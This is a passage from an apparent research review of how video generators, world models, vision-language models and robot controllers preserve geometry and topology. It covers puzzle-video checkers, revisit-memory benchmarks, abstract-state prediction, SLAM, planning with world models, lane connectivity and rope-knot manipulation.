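The generator may not be responsible for the zeros on Pipe and One Stroke. Ge and colleagues also gave Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and InternVL3.5-241B an exact text description of the board. Gemini's score on Swap rose from 13% to 47%, but both models stayed at or near zero on Pipe and One Stroke, so even perfect drawings might not have helped them there. GPT-5.6-Luna is more informative because it solved 31 of the 105 Pipe puzzles by itself. It solved 21 with drawings and between 6 and 10 when each puzzle came with one generated video instead. Videos had less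 effect on Untangle, except that InternVL's score unexpectedly rose from 3.8% to 27.6% with videos from ByteDance's Seedance-2.0-Mini. It stayed below 6% with the other two generators.

### Checking a video frame by frame

A planner's score can't measure whether a video followed the rules before its last frame. To test this process validity directly, Ge and colleagues had six video generators each make 105 videos for each of Pipe, One Stroke and Untangle, 1,890 in total. The abstract counts seven generators because it includes Seedance-2.0-Mini, which they used only with the planners.

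An automatic checker then processed each video:

1. It took 41 evenly spaced frames, including the first and the last.
2. Image-processing software turned each frame into a puzzle state. For Pipe, this is a list of the occupied cells, the shape of each piece and the direction it points.
3. Static checks tested up to four of the frames. In Pipe, for example, every piece connected to the source must be green and every other piece blue.
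4. Dynamic checks compared each frame with the next. In Pipe, no piece may appear, vanish or change shape, and at most one may turn, by no more than a quarter turn.
5. A last check tested whether the final frame showed a solved puzzle.

A video counted as process-valid only if it passed every check that applied. The table shows the percentage that passed the last check alone.

| Generator | Pipe | Untangle | One Stroke |
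|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 3.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| LTX-2.5 | 35.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Veo-3.1-Lite | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 13.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Seedance-2.5 | 16.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

Of the 1,890 videos, 153 (8%) ended in a solved state, and none was process-valid. Only four passed all the dynamic checks for their puzzle. In Pipe, no generator kept the shapes of the pieces constant in more than 1% of its videos, so many of the solved boards were probably not the boards the generator started with. For any one generator and puzzle, zero passes in 105 videos is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

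The reliability of these figures depends on the checker. Ge and colleagues had a reviewer inspect 180 videos from LTX-2.3 and Wan2.2, who agreed with the checker's decision every time. But because no video passed overall, the audit cannot show how often the checker would reject a legal video. Running the checker on rendered videos of correct solutions would test that.

The audit also found that the software read the puzzle state exactly in only 61% of the videos, and in 3% of LTX-2.3's Untangle videos. Of 42 videos whose puzzle state the reviewer could not make out, the software accepted 38 as readable. This undermines one of the two highest success rates in the table, LTX-2.3's 32.4% on Untangle, because the reviewer could make out the puzzle in only 2 of 30 Untangle videos from that generator. The other, 35.2% on Pipe, comes from LTX-2.5, which was not in the audit.

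Misreadings could also make a legal video fail, but people who examined 119 other Wan2.2 videos by hand found similar results. They marked 116 as containing an impossible change from one moment to the next, and 93 as changing a topological property that should have stayed fixed. The checker may also miss some topological errors. In Untangle, it does not track which rope is on top and ignores changes in the number of crossings while a rope end is moving, so one rope could slip through another without failing that check.

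### Rules differ between tests, and training helps

Other tests of video models use different criteria for failure. *VGI-Bench* (2026) has a toy car drive through a maze and fails any video in which the car crosses a wall or jumps, or the layout changes, but allows the car to graze a wall. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) ignores everything after the first violation, so a video succeeds if the runner reaches the goal before then. The final state alone can be misleading. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) describes a video in which the puck should move to a hole, but the hole moves to the puck instead.

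Training on puzzles can raise scores well above zero. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to generate mazes and other puzzles with known legal solutions, which provide both training videos and a way to reward correct ones. According to *ViDecide* (2026), these rewards are lenient because the maze reward depends on the last frame and the reward for Sokoban, a box-pushing game, allows up to half of a video's steps to be invalid.

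*ViDecide* applies a strict test to two kinds of video model on Sokoban. A bidirectional model, which generates all frames together so that later frames can influence earlier ones, reached the goal in 98.2% of videos but obeyed every rule in only 50.8%. A causal model, which generates each frame from the frames before it, lost only 0.5 points when the test became strict. A plausible reason is that a bidirectional model can generate a solved ending and then fill in the middle with frames that merely look smooth, whereas a causal model has to reach the ending from the current position. The zero in MindTopo is therefore a result for general-purpose generators, not a limit on all video models. It is also easier to keep states legal in Sokoban than with ropes, because each Sokoban state is only a few positions on a grid.

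### Returning to the same place

Few scenes come with puzzle rules, so for ordinary streets and rooms researchers test whether the world stays the same when the camera leaves and comes back. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMark*, gave ten interactive video models the same instructions, such as "forward" or "turn left", in 500 cases lasting 20 to 60 seconds. They score memory at three scales, each from 0 to 100:

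- Local memory falls when the picture cuts or changes abruptly between neighbouring moments.
- Global memory falls when a reconstruction network finds that the frames imply contradictory three-dimensional positions.
- Revisit memory compares pictures from the way out with pictures from the way back.

On realistic first-person scenes, local memory scores ranged from 91 to 99 and revisit memory scores from 72 to 93, but global memory scores ranged from 34 to 76. DreamX-World scored 93 on local memory but had the lowest global memory score, so a video can look smooth throughout while its geometry contradicts itself. In painted and other stylized scenes, global memory fell for all ten models, by 7.4 points on average. Forty people compared pairs of videos, and their choices agreed with the revisit scores in 93.3% of the pairs where they had a preference. Xu and colleagues left global memory out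 of that comparison because people cannot judge it by eye, so the comparison does not validate the global scores.

A simple revisit score has a flaw. A model that barely moves the camera will return to a nearly identical picture without having remembered anything. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this with two comparisons from the same video. Let s_rev be the similarity between the first visit and the return, s_base the similarity of two frames equally far apart in time that are not a return, and s_short the similarity of two frames close together. Their score is

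(s_rev − s_base) ÷ (s_short − s_base).

If the three similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.67. If the camera hardly moves and the return is no more similar than any other pair, the score is zero, even if the raw similarity is high.

DreamX-World-Memo scored highest of seven video models, at 0.706, followed by HY-WorldPlay at 0.485. WonderWorld, which builds an explicit 3D scene and renders it, scored 1.510. A score above 1 means that frames from the return visit matched the first visit better than neighbouring frames matched each other, as a renderer's should when the camera comes back to the same point.

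The correction changes how some models compare:

| Model | WorldMark, revisit memory | R2M-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-WM | 82.1 | 0.016 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 80.4 | 0.403 |
| LingBot-World | 79.3 | 0.100 |

On WorldMark the three look almost equal, with SANA-WM slightly ahead, while on R2M-Bench SANA-WM shows practically no memory of the place. Different scenes, camera paths and model settings may explain part of the disagreement. The corrected score is also not clearly closer to human judgment than raw similarity. Its correlation with people's consistency ratings was 0.547, against 0.594 for raw similarity. Gu and colleagues argue that raw similarity does better partly because it favors slow videos. But after they controlled for motion, camera control and path type, the correlations fell to 0.106 and 0.221, so neither score then predicts the ratings well.

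Returning to a view only once is also a weak test of memory. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turned the camera away and back three times and compared each return with the original view. Between the first and third returns, the average score of nine models fell by 0.205 for object shape and by 0.196 for scene reconstruction, on scales from 0 to 1. Part of the decline comes from the camera failing to return to the same angle, but the scene reconstruction score still fell by 0.139 when the camera returned correctly. These models build each new stretch of video on their own earlier output, so mistakes accumulate.

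WorldMemBench also tests change that happens out of sight, such as an event that should have progressed by the time the camera returns. HY-WorldPlay led on all seven measures of static memory but scored only 0.294 on such events, while LingBot-World scored 0.808. Zhou and colleagues conclude that preserving content and tracking change are separate challenges. However, HY-WorldPlay's low score comes mainly from failing to start events. It started only 31.7% of the events it was told to start, and an event that never starts scores zero. On the events that did start, it must have earned about 93% of the points (0.294 ÷ 0.317).

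The groups that built all three benchmarks tested their own models on them. AlayaWorld, from the laboratory that built WorldMark, had the best global and revisit memory on that benchmark, and the team that built R2M-Bench also made the top video model on it. The benchmarks score appearance and geometry, and none directly tests whether a doorway still connects the same two rooms.

### Adding explicit geometry

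WonderWorld's high score suggests that it would help to store the scene as geometry and use the video model only to render it. *WorldWeave* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for landscapes and villages. An AI agent and ordinary programs build a 3D world of terrain, roads and buildings, and never alter a part once they have accepted it. For each camera path, software computes a depth map for every frame, and the video model MiniMax-H3 generates a video that follows the depth maps. The video never changes the stored world, so its mistakes cannot accumulate there.

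On 120 tasks, WorldWeave scored 2.30 for structural memory, its measure of revisits, compared with 0.438 for MiniMax-H3 alone. Its score for following the requested camera path rose from 50.8 to 72.3, and one measure of geometric error fell by 32%. In 20 selected cases, people rated the consistency of its objects 4.73 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for Echo-WM, the strongest rival world model.

The comparison with MiniMax-H3 is strong evidence that correct depth maps help this video model, but weaker evidence that explicit geometry is necessary. Echo-WM scored 2.21 on structural memory and the general video model Seedance 2.0 scored 2.14, both without any depth from the constructed world. The model with depth maps has only a small lead over them, and Huang and colleagues report that this score varies noticeably with the random seed. They also built every test scene themselves, so the geometry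 was correct from the start. A system that had to estimate geometry from photographs would be subject to the same errors that limit scene graphs.

Depth would also be useful for topology, because a sufficiently sharp depth map records which strand is nearer at every crossing. But WorldWeave uses depth only as guidance, which the video model may not follow exactly, and its stored world is static. The program that keeps the geometry can guarantee that a road stays connected in the stored world, but not that it looks connected in the video. MiniMax-H3 was also one of the six generators in MindTopo, where it produced no legal video.

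A world model can also use geometric information only during training. *Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compresses everything a model has seen into a memory of fixed size. During training, an extra network must use that memory to predict, for any earlier camera position, the features that VGGT, a reconstruction network, extracts from the image taken there. Memory that stored only colours and textures would fail at this. After training, the model no longer needs VGGT or the extra network.

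| Version | Geometric consistency (0–100, higher is better) | Pixel error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No geometry in training | 58.80 | 0.0628 |
| Geometry taught to the video generator | 63.40 | 0.0623 |
| Geometry taught to the memory | 81.70 | 0.0614 |

Teaching geometry to the memory raised the consistency score by almost 23 points, compared with less than five for teaching it to the generator. The score measures whether a video's frames agree with each other, so a video with a coherent but wrong layout could score well. Pixel error, which compares the video with the true one, fell by only 2%.

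### Why accurate pixels can break a topological rule

The small change in pixel error points to a general problem. Suppose a frame has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the true picture shows an unbroken fence. A predictor leaves a gap 4 pixels wide and 10 high, and each of those 40 pixels is wrong by 0.5. The mean squared error is

40 × 0.5² ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001.

A second predictor draws the fence perfectly but makes the whole picture brighter by 0.01. Its error is 0.01² = 0.0001, ten times the first predictor's. By this measure the first prediction is better, even though its fence has a gap that the sheep can get through. The total pixel error of the best version that Wei and colleagues trained is about 6,000 times the error from the gap, so closing every such gap would barely reduce the total.

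A second problem is that the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If a rope could swing round either side of a post, that average may put the rope where the post is. Modern video generators avoid most of the resulting blur by sampling one outcome, but the usual training objective has no term that rules out impossible outcomes. Their errors may also not be visible in any single frame. For example, a red strand can lie over a blue one in one frame and under it in a later frame. Each frame is possible on its own, and only comparing them reveals that the strands passed through each other.

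### Predicting abstract states

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture avoids the pixel problem by predicting an abstract representation instead. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets out the training objective. An encoder f turns the current observation x into a vector z_x = f(x) and the later observation y into z_y = f(y). A predictor g then estimates the second vector from the first and a condition c, such as an action, and training minimizes the distance

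d(g(z_x, c), z_y).

In the fence example, brightness could disappear from the vector, and the gap could be a large part of what remains.

An encoder can meet the objective perfectly by turning every picture into the same vector, but that vector then contains no information about the picture. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) and *LeWorldModel* (2026) both treat preventing this collapse as a central problem. The usual remedies force the vectors to differ between observations but do not specify which differences they must capture, so a vector that kept the colour of the fence and dropped the gap could satisfy them.

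So far, the clearest evidence for abstract prediction is its speed. *LeWorldModel* has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, with competitive results on simple control tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a model for controlling robots, plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates pixels.

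There is less evidence on accuracy. The review also cites UWM-JEPA, which scored 0.77 on predicting five steps ahead with part of the scene hidden, against 0.53 for another predictor of the same size. Both predict abstract states, so the result doesn't compare predicting vectors with predicting pixels. A probing study in the review is more relevant. It found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct the picture, makes its vectors informative about actions. None of these results concerns connection, enclosure or knots.

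Testing such a model for topology would be harder than testing a video generator. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that without a decoder, there is no picture to show what the encoder has learned. MindTopo's checker needs frames that it can turn into a puzzle state. Without frames, researchers would first have to train a probe to read, say, the order of strands at each crossing from the predicted vectors. They could then check each predicted step against the legal moves, although a step that looks illegal might be the probe's error rather than the model's.

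## Evidence from robots and vehicles

Robot trials can test a model that predicts abstract states without decoding its predictions, because people can see whether the gripper closes on the cup. They also expose mistakes that a prediction score hides, such as a single wrong step that opens the gripper and drops the object. But physical trials are slow, so most studies run few of them on a handful of tasks, and the system's developers usually run and report the trials themselves.

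### Maps and predictive control

Robots handled geometry well long before language models existed. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map of an unfamiliar place while tracking its position on that map. It estimates its movement from its wheels or from successive camera images, and adds what its sensors detect to the map.

A small error in heading causes a position error that grows with distance. Suppose a robot starts at a door in the corner of a square ring of four 40 m corridors, drives all the way round, and misjudges the last corner by one degree. When it returns to the door, its position estimate is off by 70 cm, so the map shows a second door 70 cm from the first. SLAM software corrects this with a loop closure, in which it recognises the door and adjusts all the earlier position estimates together until the two doors coincide. The metric error had caused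 a topological one, since the ring on the map did not close, and the correction removes both.

Many SLAM systems store the map as an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small cells and gives each a probability of containing an obstacle. Suppose a laser reading is four times as likely when a cell is occupied as when it is empty. If the odds start even, two such independent readings raise them to 16 to 1, a 94% probability that the cell is occupied. A contrary reading of the same strength lowers them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Because each cell's probability combines several readings, occasional sensor errors do little harm.

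Connectivity is then simple to compute. For a round robot with a radius of 30 cm, the software marks every cell within 30 cm of an obstacle as blocked, and a standard search finds a route through the remaining cells if there is one. A doorway 70 cm wide leaves a passable strip of 10 cm, so a 5 cm error in each wall's position could close it on the map. The robot can also explore systematically by repeatedly heading for the edge of the known area. *NavOne* (2026) describes this method, called frontier-based exploration, as a principled way to cover a whole building.

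Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* that such systems become fragile when localisation errors build up, obstacles move, or a place no longer matches its map. The systems also work better with goals given as coordinates than with requests such as "go to the chair beside the window".

Moving a robot arm or a vehicle also requires choosing actions. Model predictive control does this in a loop. The controller proposes many short sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. It executes only the first action, then observes the result and starts again. If each predicted step adds an error of 1 cm, a ten-step plan carried out without new observations could end 10 cm off target. Because the controller observes the result after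 every step, it never acts on a prediction that is ten steps old.

### Planning over predicted features

V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta, combines this loop with LeCun's idea of predicting an abstract representation. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), it controlled Franka robot arms in two laboratories without training for those settings. It succeeded in 80% of attempts on one pick-and-place test and 65% on another, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a general robot policy. The success rates in each laboratory are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per test. That is enough to show an advantage over Octo but not to estimate the rates precisely. People also divided the task into stages by giving the robot three goal images, which it pursued in turn for 4, 10 and 4 steps.

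Its successor needs only one goal image. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 public data sets from 12 kinds of robot. The data contain 15,022 hours of video, of which 6,692 hours have matching records of the robot's actions. The system chooses an action as follows:

1. A fixed encoder, which robot training never changes, turns each camera image into a grid of vectors. An image of 240 by 320 pixels gives 300 vectors of 1,664 numbers each.
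2. The predictor takes the recent vectors z, the actions a and the arm's own position s, and estimates the vectors of the next frame. It feeds its estimates back in to predict further ahead.
3. The encoder also converts the goal image into vectors, z_goal.
4. The planner samples many sequences of H actions and looks for the one that minimises ‖ẑ(t+H) − z_goal‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and goal vectors. It concentrates each new round of samples around the best of the last.
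5. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, looks again and replans.

No step reconstructs an image. Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder only so that people could inspect the predictions. Planning takes several seconds on a group of processors, even with the largest model.

They tested the models on a real Franka arm with two cameras. For context, they also ran two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which convert camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The table gives success rates in percent.

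| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One image | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | One image | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

The world-model planner is far better at grasping and lifting, and the VLAs are better at pick-and-place, the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the VLAs fail at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the data used to fine-tune them. They also warn against a direct comparison. To make a goal image, someone ran a preset motion and placed the object by hand, so the image shows exactly where everything should end up, which an instruction to lift a cup does not. RoboJEPA's lead on the easier tasks may therefore come partly from a more informative goal. The VLAs had also been fine-tuned on DROID, a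 set of recordings from the same kind of arm, whereas RoboJEPA learned from a mixture that includes DROID.

The comparison between RoboJEPA models of different sizes is cleaner because the cameras, goal images and planner stayed the same. Success generally rose with model size, which is good evidence that better prediction itself improves control. Models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object.

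A simulated task tests geometry more directly by requiring a robot arm to reach a target behind a kitchen appliance, where moving in a straight line fails. At first, small models often beat large ones. Zholus and colleagues then changed the last phase of training so that the models predicted ten steps ahead instead of two. The larger models then clearly outperformed the smaller ones, and with models below 300 million parameters, the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. A model can predict the next frame well and still be unable to plan a detour. However, the new training also used sharper images, so the longer predictions may not explain all of the improvement.

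### Learning behaviour inside a world model

RoboJEPA searches for an action every time it moves. Agents in the Dreamer line do their searching beforehand: a policy, a network that chooses actions, practises inside the world model and then acts without planning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built Dreamer 4 for the video game Minecraft. They trained it in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

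1. One network learned to compress video frames, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The second network also learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. The policy then played inside predicted sequences, and training favoured the actions that led to better results than expected. The world model no longer changed, and the agent never touched the real game.

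Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A VLA built on Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, learned from the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

Both agents received the same images, so sensors do not explain the difference. Dreamer 4 did not have more data overall, because the VLA's base model, Gemma 3, had already learned from far more images and text. But the world model learned from the entire collection, while the VLA learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks. An intermediate version, which imitated players but started from the world model, beat the VLA, and practice inside the model improved it further. The gain therefore seems to come from both learning to predict video and practising with rewards, which plain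 imitation does not use.

The world model is accurate over short periods. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best rival model, which tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. However, its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. Hafner and colleagues also trained it on robot videos, where it generated plausible responses to new commands, but they did not use it to control a robot. The evidence that it improves control comes from a game with exact rules, which rope and cloth do not have.

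### Vision-language models as controllers

On robots, VLMs usually decide what to do next, and another system produces the movements. This division makes sense because Huang, Zhao and colleagues measured position errors of about a metre for the best general models. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is designed to work this way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that watches continuous video, breaks a job into steps and calls other software, such as a VLA or a navigation program, to carry them out.

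Google tested how well the model directs such tools in three set-ups, with a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person operating the robot remotely. A person can carry out almost any sensible command, so failures in the third set-up mostly reflect the model's bad decisions. ER 2 beat its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three. It sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, and found the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These video tests measure timing more than geometry, and all the results come from the developer. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that users must not rely on the model in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transport.

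*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon et al., 2026) examines where a VLM fails when it controls a robot by itself. Its benchmark, EMRD, places a simulated robot in an unfamiliar building during an evacuation alarm. The model has to explore the rooms, record what is in them and name the safest place to gather. At each step it receives a camera image and the robot's coordinates, so it doesn't have to do the localisation part of SLAM. It moves the robot with simple commands, such as turning 90 degrees or going through a visible doorway.

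The experiment covered eleven models in 16 buildings, for 5,552 episodes in total. In one version, an external program stored the model's map as notes. In the other, the model had the full history of images and answers but no stored map. The table gives percentages under normal conditions.

| Model | Rooms entered, with notes | Rooms entered, without notes | Seen objects on final map, with notes | Seen objects on final map, without notes |
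|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 | 100 | 90 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 | 95 | 77 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | 93 | 64 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 | 67 | 65 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51 | 63 | 59 | 28 |

Exploration was the main bottleneck for open-weight models. With notes, they reached every room in only 4% of episodes, and many stopped on their own with rooms still unvisited. A frontier-based explorer would not stop early, because it continues until no reachable edge of the known area remains, but La Malfa and colleagues did not include one.

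Without notes, the open-weight models' final maps contained 29% of the objects they had seen, compared with 56% with notes. Of the 27-point difference, 15 points were objects the models never wrote down and 12 were objects they wrote down and later dropped. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol stopped early in 74% of episodes with notes, compared with 21% and 10% without. A model with notes sees only the current image and a record of its last three steps, so the two versions differ in more than the map. The model may stop early because it no longer has the earlier images, or because a tidy list of rooms looks complete.

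Choosing a room was a separate weakness. La Malfa and colleagues count a choice as sound if no other room the robot entered was at least as good on all four criteria (hazards, passage, access and space) and better on at least one. With notes, Gemini 4 Argon chose soundly in 74% of episodes, against 42% for a random choice among the same rooms. However, 40% of the checkable claims in its explanations were wrong, the highest rate of any model. When the researchers swapped the names of two rooms and left the objects and doors alone, closed-weight models switched to the room that now had their original choice's name in 22% of cases, compared with 5% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. The effect was significant for 7 of the 11 models but absent for Gemini 4 Argon.

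Motion noise made the reported position drift, and Gemini 4 Argon's errors in placing objects grew by 60%. Loop closure is meant to correct this kind of drift. The scores probably understate what the strongest models can do, because La Malfa and colleagues switched off reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon to save money.

### Which lane leads where

A self-driving car needs to know which lanes connect, and at a junction this matters more than the exact width of the road. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Lane Topology Awareness in Autonomous Driving?*, gave VLMs a view from the front of a car and a corrected top-down drawing of the lanes, so errors in detecting the lanes could not affect the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether two marked segments join end to end 83.9% of the time, GPT-4o 81.5% and Claude 3.5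 Sonnet 76.2%, compared with 48.7% for random answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 53.4% on whether two arrows point the same way, about the same as guessing.

Accuracy alone hid some failures. InternVL3-8B answered 51.3% of the connection questions correctly but found only 2.9% of the real connections, so it was answering "no" almost every time. Two models built for driving averaged 50.3% and 47.1% over the four tasks, against 46.0% for random answers. All of these models are much older than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

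The question about two segments also tests less topological reasoning than it seems to, because a model can answer it by checking whether two ends touch. In *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same flaw in OpenLane-V2, the standard benchmark for specialised lane networks. Its labels include an invisible line for each path through a junction, so connected lanes always share an endpoint. A rule with no learning, which links two detected lanes if the end of one lies within 3 m of the start of the other, achieved 92.8% to 96.5% of the best possible score on connections at junctions, about the same as the trained networks.

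Kim and colleagues then removed the lines inside junctions and labelled each entry lane directly with the exits it can reach. The 3-metre rule's score fell to between 0.3% and 0.4%. Their network, TopoReach, compares the directions of two lanes and considers the surrounding layout. It beat the strongest rival by 5.9 points on lane connections and stayed ahead when every method received the true lanes, which rules out better lane detection as the explanation. The comparison covers only specialised networks, and nobody appears to have run current VLMs on the new labels.

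A network can also use knowledge of typical roads to fill in missing connections. *Generative Lane Topology Reasoning via Autoregressive Model with Geometry Prior* (2026) presents TopoGPT, which learned from a large collection of maps. It inferred lanes that a competing system missed at a partly hidden junction, but the evidence comes from two selected scenes. Like an imagined view, such knowledge can be wrong about the actual road, since the junction ahead may not be typical.

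### Ropes, cables and knots

A robot can move a rope or cable to the right position and still fail. In *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies*, Wu, Kumar and Berenson (2026) show a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the tip of a cable towards its goal but leaves it outside the loop it should pass through. They detect this with the linking number, which counts how many times one closed loop winds through another. It can be computed from a drawing by giving each crossing between the two loops a value of +1 or −1, according to the directions of the strands, and halving the sum. Two linked rings have two crossings of the same sign, so their linking number is 1 or −1. If one ring lies on top of the other without being linked, the signs are opposite and the linking number is 0. Because a cable is open, Wu and colleagues close the loop with imaginary straight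 lines from the robot's hands to the places they should grasp.

A simulator computes the number exactly and generates examples of how to correct a wrong one. A fine-tuned VLM then learns to estimate the number from camera images and to draw an arrow on them for the VLA to follow. In a real box-pickup task, the method beat the best alternative by 40 percentage points. The robot runs no world model, so the gain doesn't come from one. The unaided VLA had learned only from ordinary demonstrations, so comparing it with the full method cannot separate the effect of the arrows from that of the extra training examples.

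*TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) plans explicitly over topology. The system lists the crossings of the current rope and the target knot, then finds a series of moves, mostly Reidemeister moves, to get from one to the other. A policy trained by reinforcement learning carries out each move with several grabs. On ten four-crossing targets with five runs each, the best version succeeded in 13 of 50 runs (26%) and its predecessor in 5 (10%). On a varied set of three-crossing targets, their success rates were 61% and 0%.

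All of this took place in a physics simulator, where the planner had the rope's exact position and the gripper could move freely without an arm. When a move failed, the planner could also go back to an earlier state of the rope and try again. A physical robot would have to find the whole sequence in simulation first or undo its own mistakes.

Learned models of rope motion also make topological errors. *RopeDreamer* (Missal, Domingues and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dreamer-style model to predict the shape of a simulated rope over 50 steps. The model stores the rope as a chain of rotations between links of fixed length, so a predicted rope cannot stretch. Missal and colleagues check the topology by following the rope from end to end and listing each crossing as over or under. Over the 50 steps, the predicted list matched the true one in 38% to 65% of cases, while all the rival models fell below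 10% by step 30. Giving a rival model the same rotations didn't help, so the advantage probably comes from how *RopeDreamer*'s model represents change over time. The check is strict, because a harmless twist also changes the list. Even so, a planner that relied on the 50-step prediction would often have the wrong crossings.

Topologically correct plans can also fail for physical reasons. In *RoboHitch* (2026), a robot tied a hitch knot in 42 of 50 attempts with the kind of rope it had trained on, 3 of 5 with a thicker rope, and 0 of 5 with a polypropylene rope. The polypropylene rope was so stiff that it sprang back out of shape. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the true rate with the stiff rope were 45%, the robot would still fail all five attempts about one time in twenty.

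### Comparisons on the same task

No published trial appears to have tested a language-based controller, a world-model planner and a classical mapping system on the same physical task. The existing pairwise comparisons each leave something uncontrolled. RoboJEPA and the VLAs ran on the same robot but received different kinds of goal. Dreamer 4 and the VLA it was compared with used the same images and recordings, but they were tested in a game rather than on a physical task.

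The closest evidence on navigation comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a physical robot in ten real scenes with spoken-style instructions, such as to go to the kitchen and stop near the sink. A single network that turned colour images directly into movements succeeded in 61% of simulated runs but only 22% of real ones. A hierarchical system, which chooses the next waypoint and leaves the driving to a separate controller, succeeded in 51% of real runs. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater robustness, but only in the set-ups they tested. The single network had only a colour camera, and the two systems differ in many parts, so the result does not show that separating waypoint choice from driving caused the gain.

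The drop from 61% to 22% matters for most of the topological evidence from robots, because the knot planner, the rope model and the evacuation study all ran in simulators. Their rankings may hold on physical machines, but their success rates probably will not.
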